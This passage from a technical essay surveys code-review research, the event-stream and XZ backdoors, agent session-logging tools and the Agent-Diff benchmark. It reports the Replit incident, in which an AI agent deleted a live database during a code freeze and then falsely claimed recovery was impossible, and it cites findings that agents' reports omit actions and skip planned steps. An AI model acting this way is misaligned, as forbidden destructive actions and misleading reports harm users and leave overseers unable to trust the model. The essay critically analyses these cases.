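| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time in seconds | 853 | 802 | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help people find faults, save time or improve their answers to questions about the purpose of the change. The only significant difference was in false alarms, and it came from seven comments. Di Biase and colleagues chose not to correct for the number of tests they ran. Even a simple correction for the four tests in the table would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.013, and the difference in false alarms would no longer be significant.

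With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The change was also small, and someone who has to separate six purposes in two thousand lines may gain much more from splitting. Screen recordings showed that participants with separate pull requests opened more of the related files to see how the code fitted together, which may be how splitting helps. Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting changes because, they argue, it does no harm and may help. This is reasonable, but the case for atomic commits still rests more on `git revert` and `git bisect` than on better reviews.

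The experiment does not show what happens when a message describes only part of a tangled change. Both groups saw the same descriptions, which were little more than titles, so no one had a detailed but partly misleading account to rely on.

### Reading order and attention

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that file order affects what reviewers notice. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files near the top of the list received more comments than files further down, after accounting for the size of the changes and other differences.

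To test whether position was the cause, they asked 106 developers to review five files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. Half of the participants saw those two files swapped. One fault was in a discount calculation. According to a comment above the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The odds of finding this fault were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if half of the reviewers would find it in the first file, only about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference to finding the other fault, a missing `break` statement that made the program charge too much for shipping to the United Kingdom.

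Readers had to compare a sentence with the code below it to find the discount fault, just as they would to find an inconsistency between a commit message and its code. The missing `break` was visible in the code alone. Comparing text with code may suffer most as attention fades, but an experiment with one fault of each kind can't establish that.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who saw the tests before the main code found more faults in the tests and the same proportion of faults in the main code. It also summarises three eye-tracking studies, which suggest that reviewers first look over all the changed lines and then return to particular parts. In one early study cited by di Biase and colleagues, people who hurried the first look took longer to find the faults.

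People seem to spend their time differently when they know or believe that a model wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes and found that they spent more time on code labeled as written by a language model, but gave it the same scrutiny. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 survey respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-authored pull requests than for human ones, and coordinating with other people ranked slightly higher. The rankings are self-reported and relative, so they don't show whether people review AI-authored changes more thoroughly.

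### The effect of descriptions on reviewers

Experiments on the description itself are harder to find. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) notes that many projects publish advice on writing descriptions, but that nobody had studied empirically how descriptions affect reviews. It compares the elements of descriptions with outcomes such as merging, delay and the number of comments, and finds that the associations vary by outcome. Like the associations between commit messages and faults, these can't separate the effect of a good description from the effect of a careful author.

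*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool at Meta that suggests code in response to reviewers' comments, so that authors can fix problems faster. In a randomised trial, reviewers who could see the suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. The slowdown disappeared in a second trial, in which the tool kept the suggestions collapsed for reviewers. The trials measured time but not the number of faults found, so the extra reading may have been useful. An AI-written summary above every diff could also slow reviewers down, especially if they feel obliged to check it.

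An earlier comment can also help. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and others in which a review comment about one fault reminded reviewers of a kind of fault they don't usually look for, and they did not overlook the other kinds. The experimenters had expected reviewers to look for more of the same kind and miss the rest. But the comment was true, and a false or incomplete message might have a different effect.

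### Whether to read the diff before the message

Google's guide tells reviewers to start with the description. This makes sense because a reviewer has to know what the code should do before she can notice that it does something else. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced developers carry out 25 reviews from their own work, of changes ranging from 2 to 34,520 lines. The reviewers typically built up some context before inspecting the code, which they then compared with the solution they expected or would have preferred. Without the message, they would have had to form that expectation from other sources.

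The argument for reading the diff first is that the message also affects where a reviewer looks. Fregnan and colleagues recommend that authors use the description to suggest where to start, which works well if the author is honest and knows which parts are difficult. But if Ana's message omits the wider thumbnails, it draws attention away from them, and a reviewer who starts with the diff may be more likely to notice the omission. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that AI reviewers' verdicts on the same code can also change when the accompanying text changes.

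None of the experiments described here varied whether reviewers saw the message or the diff first, so they don't settle whether that order affects reviews. Fregnan and colleagues' results make such an effect plausible, but those results concern the order of files.

A compromise is to split the message, showing the reason for the change before the diff and the description of what changed after it. Reviewers gain little from delaying the reason, since it is seldom in the diff, but they can use the diff to form their own view of what changed before reading the author's. The kernel's rule that authors describe the problem before the change already puts the two parts in this order. A review tool could show Ana's sentences about slow mobile connections, then the diff, then her account of what she did. This is easy to arrange for an AI reviewer, with one model call to describe the diff without the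 message and a second to compare the two descriptions. It would take people more time, which would be worthwhile only if they caught more omissions. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a tangled commit whose message leaves out one of the changes, varying whether they see the message or the diff first, and counting how many notice the omission.

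## Incidents in which the description and the change differed

Researchers who plant an error in a commit message know that the diff exposes it, but outside an experiment, nobody can be sure that it will. Comparing a message with a diff didn't show people what had happened in two attacks on open-source software, in quiet repairs of security holes, or in an AI agent's deletion of a live database.

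### event-stream: a true message and a harmful package

event-stream is a JavaScript package, a piece of reusable code that other programs install. In 2018 it had about 1.5 million downloads a week. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and late that summer he handed it over to a volunteer who went by the name right9ctrl.

According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022), right9ctrl committed a change titled "Add flatmap dependency" on 9 September. The diff added the package flatmap-stream to event-stream's dependencies. The package was harmless at that point, but version 0.1.1, released on 5 October, contained code that stole keys from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet.

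The harmful version of flatmap-stream reached event-stream's users without any further change to event-stream, because the September commit had asked for `^0.1.0` and the caret also allows later compatible versions. By October, right9ctrl had removed the dependency and released the result as version 4.0.0, but people who installed version 3 still received flatmap-stream. Anyone who inspected only the latest event-stream code would not have found the dependency.

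*CodeFuse-CommitEval* presents the event-stream incident as a notable example of message-code inconsistency, and states that the message "described a routine update" while the diff added the harmful dependency. The original records don't support this. Neither the GitHub issue (2018) that exposed the attack nor npm's report, *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), mentions the commit message. Arvanitis and colleagues list a commit title that accurately names the change in the diff but gives no reason for it.

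*CodeFuse-CommitEval* also states that the backdoor went unnoticed for "several months", but the harmful version circulated for 46 days before anyone reported it, according to *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019). The paper by Arvanitis and colleagues dates the public announcement to 5 October in its abstract but to 20 November in its timeline.

A suspicious reader would have needed to look beyond the commit. *event-stream, npm, and trust* (Edge, 2018) points out that flatmap-stream had one contributor and no downloads before event-stream adopted it. Reading flatmap-stream's repository would not have been enough either, because the npm package contained a file that the repository lacked.

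On 29 October, the developer Jayden Seric reported that nodemon, a programming tool that relied on event-stream, was printing an unexpected warning about an outdated function. Three weeks later, another developer, Ayrton Sparling, traced the warning to flatmap-stream and opened the GitHub issue. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) concludes that the attack would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning.

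npm removed the package on 26 November and dates its own notification to that morning. Seric, in an account on GitHub (2018), says he had tried to alert the company days earlier. Copay's makers first said that no public release contained the harmful code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

Edge relays the advice to lock each dependency to a version known to be good. In a project that does this, updating a dependency from 0.1.0 to 0.1.1 requires a commit, and the diff shows the new version number. This would give a reviewer a reason to look at the update, though the diff would not include the dependency's new code.

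### XZ Utils: a false reason and an incomplete history

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, seemed diligent, and became a maintainer alongside Lasse Collin. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines.

Many Linux distributions built XZ Utils from release archives, which a maintainer prepares from the repository. Jia Tan published the archive for version 5.6.0 on 24 February. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one part of the backdoor was only in the archives and the rest was in test files in the repository. Someone who read every diff in the project's history would therefore have missed a necessary part of the backdoor.

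Russ Cox explains in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) that packaging normally adds several files that the repository doesn't contain, so the mismatch between archive and repository was not suspicious in itself. Jia Tan had also signed the archives, as Collin confirmed in a statement on the project's site, Tukaani (2024). The signatures were genuine, but they showed only who had made the archives.

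This case does include a false message. On 9 March Jia Tan replaced two test files in a commit titled "Tests: Update two test files". Jia Tan wrote in the message that the original files came from random data on Jia Tan's machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed so that others could reproduce them. In fact, the new files contained an updated backdoor that no longer caused the memory errors Linux distributors had begun to see.

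The title was true, but the reason given was false, and a reviewer could not have checked that reason against the diff because the files were binary. Even with the readable diffs in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, language models caught invented purposes less often than any other type of error.

Sometimes the diff did show the sabotage. One commit in late February added a stray full stop, which switched off a security feature in some builds. Git lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the full stop.

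After the attack, Collin reviewed each of Jia Tan's commits and published his notes on the Tukaani site. He approved most of them and marked a handful as part of the backdoor. He also found ordinary mistakes in the messages of sound commits. One message overstated a bug's severity, and another left a digit out of a bug report's number. An inaccurate message was therefore a poor sign of an attack in this repository.

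Andres Freund, a developer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian Linux systems were using too much processing time. A login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He first suspected Debian's package, then realised that the problem came from XZ Utils itself. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

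Arch Linux, another distribution, responded by building XZ Utils from the Git repository, which brings what users receive closer to what reviewers can read. Building from the repository would have left out the part of the backdoor that was only in the archives, but it would still have included the test files.

### Security fixes that don't mention security

Some maintainers deliberately leave the most important fact out of a commit message. Suppose Ana discovers that a user can overwrite other people's videos by choosing a particular file name. She fixes the fault and writes "Check file names before saving". The message describes the diff accurately but omits that the old code was open to attack.

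Anyone can read a commit in a public repository immediately, but users may take days or weeks to install the new version. Ana would leave the security hole out of the message to avoid helping attackers find it in the meantime.

Although Seric complained about npm's slow response, he wrote that developers should not immediately disclose vulnerabilities to the public but should disclose active threats. Collin made a similar distinction. He thought 21 to 30 days was appropriate for ordinary security reports to XZ Utils, where Jia Tan had wanted to keep 90 days, but considered fast and full disclosure the only correct course for backdoors.

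Debian released its fix for the XZ backdoor a day before the public explanation. Freund warned Debian and other distributors privately on 28 March. That day, according to Cox's timeline, Debian replaced version 5.6.1 with a package numbered 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1. An administrator could tell from the number that the package contained the older version 5.4.5, but not that the newer one had a backdoor.

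The objection comes from people who decide which fixes to install, such as the maintainers of older kernels. If a message mentions only file names, they may skip the fix and leave their users exposed after attackers have worked out what it fixes. *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, citing a 2023 study by Reis and colleagues, warns that incomplete messages can obscure the record of security patches and lead people to miss or misclassify vulnerabilities.

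A vague message about a security fix also hides it only from people who don't read the diff. It does little to hinder an attacker who studies every change to a popular project, but an administrator who skims hundreds of titles won't see that the change matters for security. As language models make it easier to read every diff, the delay from a vague message will probably shrink.

Deliberately leaving a fact out of a commit message is most justified when the omission is temporary. A published message is fixed, so the omission is permanent unless someone later records the fact elsewhere, such as in a security advisory that cites the commit.

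### Replit: a false report and no commit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, which hosted both the app and its database. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production (live) database, which contained executives' contact details. Lemkin had told it to make no changes, which programmers call a code freeze.

Deleting database records doesn't change any file in a repository, so no diff showed the loss. Lemkin had to rely on the agent's replies and whatever he could find out from the platform.

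In posts on 18 July, which LatestLY (2025) reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback to an earlier state was impossible and that the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He then wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed.

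Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed part of this account on 20 July, saying that the agent had deleted production data and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit was separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which users could plan without risk to their code. NDTV (2025) reports that he also promised a refund and an investigation, and said users could restore backups with one click.

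That last statement fits Lemkin's report that the rollback worked, but it does not confirm what the agent had told him. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while an article based on an interview with Masad, reposted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

The agent's later confession is not a reliable record either. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it had "destroyed months of work", which is hard to reconcile with nine days of work and a successful recovery. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but an explanation that a model gives when a user presses it for one is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

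Replit's agent overstated the damage in its admission. An admission that makes its author look bad is usually easy to believe, and if Lemkin had believed this one, he might have abandoned data he could still recover.

The exaggeration also appears in a public database. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

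### Which record settled each case

| Case | Description | Diff | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | True | Complete for event-stream, but without the contents of the dependency | The published package |
| XZ Utils | False reason for replacing two files | Unreadable for those files, and without part of the release archive | The archive and the slow logins |
| Discreet security fix | True, with the danger left out | Complete | A later advisory |
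| Replit | False statement about recovery | None | Trying the rollback |

A checker that compares messages with diffs would have been little help in these incidents. It would probably have passed the event-stream commit, it could not have read the XZ test files, and it would have had nothing to examine at Replit. It might have flagged a discreet security fix if it detected from the code that the change removed a vulnerability.

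For the two attacks, comparing the published package with the repository would be more useful. Seric proposed that npm let developers submit a commit ID, from which npm would build the package. The package would then match code that anyone can inspect, although someone would still have to inspect it.

For Replit, the equivalent of a diff is a state diff, which lists the records added, deleted and altered between snapshots taken before and after a task. It would have shown that the contacts were gone, but not whether Lemkin could get them back. The agent's false statement was about what the platform could do, which a state diff doesn't record.

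These cases are not evidence of how often descriptions mislead. They are well known because they were dramatic, and people discovered the two attacks and the deletion by noticing symptoms (a warning, slow logins and missing data). A similar attack or mistake without symptoms might never have appeared in the news.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. To measure how often existing packages are attacked, it also includes a census of every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to 27 September 2026. The census counts a package as attacked if at least three clean versions appeared 30 days or more before the first malicious one, and if npm took a malicious version down.

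The count depends on the rule chosen. If the census reached back to 2018, event-stream would qualify because it had dozens of earlier releases, but flatmap-stream would not because it had only one clean version before the harmful one. Neither would belong among the 12 reconstructed attacks, because Tarr gave right9ctrl access willingly. Even a complete census of advisories would omit attacks that nobody discovered.

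## Tools that store the agent's session with the commit

A coding agent's session contains much of what the diff and the message leave out, but colleagues usually can't see it once the session ends. Suppose Ana asks an agent to stop large uploads from failing. The agent increases the number of retries, finds that each one restarts the upload from zero, raises the timeout instead and runs a test. Her colleague Tom later sees only a new number in `settings.py` and the agent's commit message. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pull request doesn't show which files an agent read before editing, which commands it ran, or how it responded when tests failed.

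Some tools now keep the session transcript as a third record beside the diff and the message. Others record only which lines came from which session, or have the agent write its main decisions into the commit message.

### How Entire links a session to a commit

Entire is a startup led by Thomas Dohmke, a former chief executive of GitHub (Bishop, 2026, *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents*). Its open-source command-line tool, launched in February 2026, works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents.

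Ana turns the tool on with the command `entire enable`, which installs hooks. A hook is a small program that Git or the agent runs automatically at set moments, such as just before a commit. While the agent works, the hooks capture her prompts, its replies and its tool calls. If the agent hands part of the task to other agents, the tool stores their sessions inside the main one, as Entire's *Core concepts* explains. It also saves snapshots of the code and the session on a temporary "shadow" branch on Ana's computer, so she can go back to an earlier point if the agent makes a mistake.

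When Ana commits, a hook adds a trailer to her message:

```
Raise upload timeout to 60 seconds

Large videos sent over mobile connections take about 45 seconds
and failed at the old limit.

Entire-Checkpoint: 4f9c02d17be8
```

The tool then copies the session data into a folder named after that ID on a separate branch, `entire/checkpoints/v1`, and removes the shadow branch. According to *How Entire works under the hood*, the folder contains the complete transcript, a file of the user's prompts, and a file with a summary, token counts and line attribution. The separate branch shares no commits with the project's own branches, so the project's history gains only the trailer. By default, pushing the code also pushes this branch.

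For the attribution, the tool compares the commit with the snapshots from the session. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions that developers recorded with Entire, give the formula:

agent-authored share = agent's lines that survive / all committed lines × 100

If the agent writes 20 lines and Ana rewrites 5 of them before committing, the share is 75%.

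Tom can pass the ID of Ana's commit to `entire checkpoint explain`, which finds the session through the trailer. Entire's *Inspect in CLI* lists options for printing only a summary or the whole transcript. An experimental command, `entire why`, finds the prompt that led to a given line of code.

The checkpoint ID is random and doesn't depend on the commit's ID, which changes whenever someone rewrites the commit. *The Entire CLI* (Scarlett, 2026) says the link can therefore survive rebasing, amending and squashing (combining several commits into one). But a random ID doesn't protect the transcript as a hash would. The commit's ID and signature cover the twelve characters in the trailer but nothing on the other branch. Someone with write access to that branch could replace the transcript, and Ana's commit would still verify. The replacement would show up in the branch's history unless they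 rewrote that too.

### Missing sessions and reluctant users

Hooks sometimes fail to run, or aren't installed yet when a session starts. Entire's *Commands* describes how to attach such a session to the last commit. If Ana discards everything the agent did and commits nothing, the transcript normally never reaches the permanent branch, so sessions that failed completely are the most likely to be missing. For this reason, Baumann and colleagues warn that their data probably overstate agents' success.

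Sessions and commits also don't match one to one. According to Entire, one session can produce several checkpoints, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. Baumann and colleagues could clearly match sessions to committed lines in only 47.7% of cases.

Other tools store sessions elsewhere. SpecStory exports each chat as a text file in the project's folder, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gathered 14,789 of these sessions from GitHub. GitHub keeps logs of its own cloud agents, including failed runs, and anyone can read those from public repositories. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions from these public logs without asking any developer to opt in.

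Independent accounts of working with Entire are scarce. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that one of its teams used the tool to share every member's sessions. The team found it useful for seeing how colleagues prompt and how their prompts affect the results, which is a different benefit from finding faults in a change. Some developers on other teams objected to sharing everything they asked an agent. Thoughtworks suggests trying the tool in collaborative teams with a strong culture of trust, but lists it under "Assess" because its experience comes from a single team.

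### Tracing a line to a conversation

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for recording which lines of code an AI system wrote. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published it in January 2026 as a draft for comment. Each record lists the files in a change, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the line numbers of the code each conversation produced. It can also label the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and name the model.

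To trace the timeout on line 15 of `settings.py`, Tom would use `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the line, look up the trace record for that commit, and find the range that includes line 15. The record may link to the conversation, but it is also valid if it only marks lines 1 to 50 as written by AI.

The specification doesn't define where to store the records or how to handle rebases. The second gap matters in Git because a record identifies its commit by ID, and rebasing changes that ID. The draft is also rough in places, with examples that give the version as "0.1.0", a form its own schema rejects. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams that want better traceability. But in a note also titled *Agent Trace* (2026), a developer who already had an agent attach a transcript to each pull request couldn't see a use for the specification's sample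 hook.

Git AI, an open-source extension that is now part of OpenAI, is a working tool for the same job. After each edit or shell command by an agent, it marks the new lines as the agent's. When Ana commits, it gathers these marks into a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing the commit or its ID. The main part of the note might look like this:

```
settings.py
  session_1 15
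tests/test_upload.py
  session_1 1-18
```

Git finds a note by the ID of its commit, so a rebase or squash, which creates commits with new IDs, would normally leave the note attached to the old commit. Git AI detects these operations and rewrites the notes to match the new commits, usually within a tenth of a second. It has a few known gaps, including `git mv`, the command for moving files.

Software makes these records during the work, so they depend less on an author's honesty than the kernel's Assisted-by trailer did, though contributors still have to install the tools. But a range of lines doesn't include the reason for a change or evidence of a test. To find those, Tom has to follow the link to the session, which Git AI keeps outside the repository. If Ana stored the session only on her laptop, he may not be able to open it.

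### Lore: decisions in the message

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes putting the most useful parts of a session into the commit message itself. The title gives the reason for the change, and trailers record constraints, rejected alternatives and warnings for whoever edits the code next. Ana's agent might write:

```
Stop large uploads from failing on mobile connections

Large videos take about 45 seconds to upload and failed at the
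30-second limit.

Constraint: An interrupted upload cannot resume
Rejected: More retries | each retry starts again from zero
Confidence: high
Scope-risk: narrow
Directive: Check server memory before raising the limit further
Tested: 45-second upload in the test suite
Not-tested: Uploads through the proxy
```

All the trailers are optional, and a project can add its own. Before editing `settings.py`, a later agent would run `lore context settings.py` to collect the recorded decisions about that file. It could also read them with ordinary Git commands, so the format works without extra software.

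Ordinary messages can already contain all of this, as Ana's original remark about retries did. Lore gives each item a fixed label, which makes items easier to search for and missing ones easier to notice, but the labels don't make the statements true. Stetsenko concedes that the format doesn't solve the problem of trust, and that people may approve poor entries without reading them properly. "Confidence: high" is the agent's opinion of its own work. "Not-tested" is easier to believe, for the same reason that the admissions required by the kernel's rules are.

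Stetsenko also argues that a message can't stop matching its code, because Git binds the two together. That is true of the change as Ana made it, but if the service is later changed to support resuming uploads, the constraint in her message will be wrong and nobody can edit it. Lore has a command that lists constraints that may be out of date.

*Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes a format between Lore and a full transcript, in which the commit message or a Git note contains each prompt and a short version of the agent's response. In its example, the user asks for a small space below a title and then for a larger one. A reader can follow the conversation but can't see the commands the agent ran.

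### Full transcript or distilled message

| | Full transcript | Distilled message |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every captured prompt, reply and tool call | Only what the writer selects |
| Length | Often hundreds of entries | About a dozen lines |
| Privacy | Shows how each person prompts | Shows only what the writer includes |
| Secrets | May contain passwords that automatic redaction misses | Short enough to check before committing |
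| Squashed commits | Survives if the linking trailer does | Survives, but entries may conflict |
| Later agents | Can search it for details | Can read all of it before an edit |

The sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 640 logged events each, far more than anyone will read for a routine change. Summaries leave out nearly all of this. Using an earlier release of the same data, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' final reports to users referred to about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions are probably trivial, and a report that listed all 59 actions in a typical session would be no use as a summary. But the agent may also leave out something Tom needs, and he can't tell that from the summary. If the project also keeps the transcript, he can check what the agent did.

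Transcripts carry a greater risk of exposing private information. Anyone can read what Entire pushes to a public repository. The tool removes passwords and access keys it detects, but Entire calls this "best-effort" and warns that the temporary branches may contain unredacted data. Before releasing their dataset, Baumann and colleagues ran two more programs over the public transcripts to remove personal details and credentials. A project can reduce this exposure by sending its transcripts to a private repository while keeping its code public. Lore has no such option because its trailers are part of the commit, so a "Not-tested" line about a login system in a public repository could reveal a possible weakness to an attacker.

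Squashing causes different problems for each. A combined message can contain several checkpoint IDs without contradiction, provided nobody deletes them while tidying up. Lore's trailers may contradict each other, for example if the first commit rejected an approach that the third adopted, so someone has to edit them. Lore's "Related" trailer also refers to other commits by ID, and these references break when a rebase or squash replaces those commits.

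### Actions and stated reasons

A transcript contains both a record of the agent's actions and the agent's own explanations of them. The software that runs the agent logs each tool call and its result, so Tom can see whether the agent ran the upload test and what the test printed. Researchers rely on these entries when they check agents' reports. The explanations, like a commit message, are text that the agent generated about itself, and storing them in a log doesn't make them more accurate. If the agent wrote that it gave up on retries because they overloaded the server, Tom can confirm from the log that it tried retries, but not that it stopped for that reason.

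Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents skipped an average of 28% of the steps in their stated plans. Changing a plan is often sensible, but a reader who treats the plan as a record of the work will wrongly believe those steps were done. They also cite experiments in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. Only 11.5% of the sessions they studied contained separate reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, so most of it was probably a summary of longer reasoning.

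Entire can also have a model summarize each session's intent, outcome and open problems. Someone has to check that summary too, but they can compare it with the transcript. Neither the summary nor the transcript covers what people do outside the session. If Ana tries an upload from her own phone and tells nobody, the transcript won't include it.

### Whether stored sessions help

In *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*, Dohmke (2026) predicts that agents with access to earlier sessions will repeat fewer mistakes and use fewer tokens, and that people will review changes much faster. He calls this a hypothesis and gives no measurements. In October the company launched its own hosting platform. Bishop reports that AI agents on the platform score each change so that developers can merge it without reading every line. Faster merging would not by itself show that reviewers understood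 the changes better.

Zhou and colleagues' results with issue reports indirectly support giving models more context. Stetsenko also mentions the Git Context Controller, which lets an agent save and branch its working notes during a task. Its developers report leading results on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Those results concern an agent's memory within one task, so they don't show whether a different agent could learn from the history months later.

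Stetsenko does not test Lore but proposes a test in which two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with Conventional Commits. Researchers would measure how often agents succeeded and how often they suggested approaches that someone had already rejected. With only one team using each format, any difference could come from the people. A cheaper and more convincing experiment would give one agent many tasks in which an earlier session had tried the obvious solution and abandoned it. Researchers would vary whether the agent saw ordinary messages, Lore trailers or full transcripts, and count how often it tried the abandoned solution again.

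## Systems that compute a diff for work outside code

Tools such as Entire and Git AI attach their records to commits, so they don't help when someone asks an agent to book a meeting, clean up a customer database or pay an invoice. Software can still compute a state diff for such work if it has a bounded state to compare, snapshots from before and after the task, stable identifiers, and a readable way to display the result. Git provides most of these automatically.

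Computing a diff requires deciding what counts as part of the state. In Git, it is the files in a folder. In a database, the rows alone may not be enough, because an agent can also do harm by giving a user new permissions or shortening how long the system keeps old data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) therefore scores damage by comparing access rights and settings as well as data. The study also planted known damage in every database system it used, to confirm that the comparison would detect it.

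Each record also needs an identifier that stays the same when its contents change. Without one, software can't determine whether a meeting was moved from 2 pm to 3 pm or deleted and replaced with a new one. Git has the same problem with renamed files.

Even old software can meet these conditions. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) had agents do 28 tasks by operating Windows programs through the screen, including some programs for dental and clinical records. Each run used a fresh virtual machine, and software took a snapshot before and after the run. For dental patient records, the test accepted only the intended changes to the database.

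### Agent-Diff

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this method to four services that many offices use: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. The benchmark, released in February 2026, scores agents by the changes they leave behind rather than the steps they take.

The researchers couldn't take snapshots of the companies' own databases, so they built replicas of the services from public documentation. An agent writes commands addressed to the real service, and software redirects them to the replica. Each run starts with its own copy of a prepared database. The software saves every table T before the agent starts and after it finishes, then computes three sets:

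added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

modified = {(x, x′) : key(x) = key(x′) and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "rows in the first set that are not in the second", and x and x′ are the old and new versions of a row. Read literally, the formulas list an edited row three times: as deleted, because its old version is missing from the later table; as added, because its new version is missing from the earlier one; and as edited. To keep the sets separate, a program must compare only the keys when it searches for added and deleted rows.

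Every task comes with a list of expected changes. Each entry gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the row's fields, and the number of rows that should match. The task also names fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. An agent passes if it makes all the expected changes and no others outside the ignored fields.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book an upload review at 2 pm on Thursday. The agent finds a dentist's appointment at that time, deletes it and books the review:

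| Key | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Dentist, Thursday, 2 pm | (none) |
| 204 | Team lunch, Friday, noon | Team lunch, Friday, noon |
| 310 | (none) | Upload review, Thursday, 2 pm |

The diff contains one added event, 310, and one deleted event, 203. The list of expected changes has only one entry, a new event with "Upload review" in its title and the right starting time. Event 310 matches that entry, but the deletion of event 203 is not on the list, so the agent fails.

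If the agent tells Ana "I've booked the upload review for Thursday at 2 pm", the report is true but incomplete, like a commit message that describes the longer timeout and omits the wider thumbnails. A test that checks only for the requested event would miss the deletion too. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own tests, which would pass an agent that also created a second record or changed something the task didn't mention. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) avoids this problem in 507 business cases by comparing the final database, field by field, with a complete correct version.

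### Results for nine models

Agent-Diff has 224 tasks: 60 for Calendar, 59 for Slack, 57 for Linear and 48 for Box. They need an average of at least 5.3 calls to the service, and in about two thirds of them the agent has to look up identifiers that the user didn't supply. One calendar task asks for a new shared calendar with two events, one of which has to fit a colleague's free time, and for the deletion of a cancelled event from another calendar. The nine models attempted each task three times without documentation for the services:

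| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% |
| Devstral 2512 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% |

Giving the models the relevant documentation raised the pass rate by an average of 7 percentage points. Pysklo and colleagues also rank the models by a score with partial credit, but the overall scores are inconsistent with the scores for the four services. Qwen3-VL's overall score of 79.2 is possible only if Linear tasks have more than half of the weight, but Grok's 74.9 is possible only if they have less than a fifth.

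These were inexpensive models from 2025, so their pass rates are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform. The pass rates also don't distinguish agents that failed because they left work undone from agents that failed because they changed too much.

More importantly, Agent-Diff is a test environment where the right answer to each task is known. Two language models drafted the tasks and the lists of expected changes, and people then reviewed and edited the tasks. When Ana asks for a meeting, nobody writes such a list. Software could compute the same kind of diff from her real calendar and show her the missing appointment, but she would have to decide whether that was a problem, since she might have told the agent the day before that the dentist had cancelled.

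### Git4Data: branches of a database

Agent-Diff deletes each database after the run, but a business needs to keep the good changes. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds commands for snapshots, branches, diffs and merges to SQL, the usual language for working with databases. An agent could correct customer records on a branch while the business kept using the live table. Ana would then review the changed rows and merge the branch if she approved.

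The researchers define the diff by counting each row in the old version as −1 and each row in the new version as +1, then adding the counts for identical rows. Unchanged rows cancel out, while an edited row leaves −1 for its old contents and +1 for its new contents. An ordinary SQL query can do this, but it has to read both versions in full. Git4Data runs inside MatrixOne, a database that never overwrites stored data. Two branches share everything written before they split, so Git4Data mostly needs to read data written after the split.

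Gou and colleagues compared the two methods on a 100 GB table:

| Operation | Git4Data | Ordinary SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Create a separate copy to work on | 0.2 seconds, 314 KB | 115 seconds, 34 GB |
| Diff after changing 1,000 rows | 0.19 seconds | 316 seconds |
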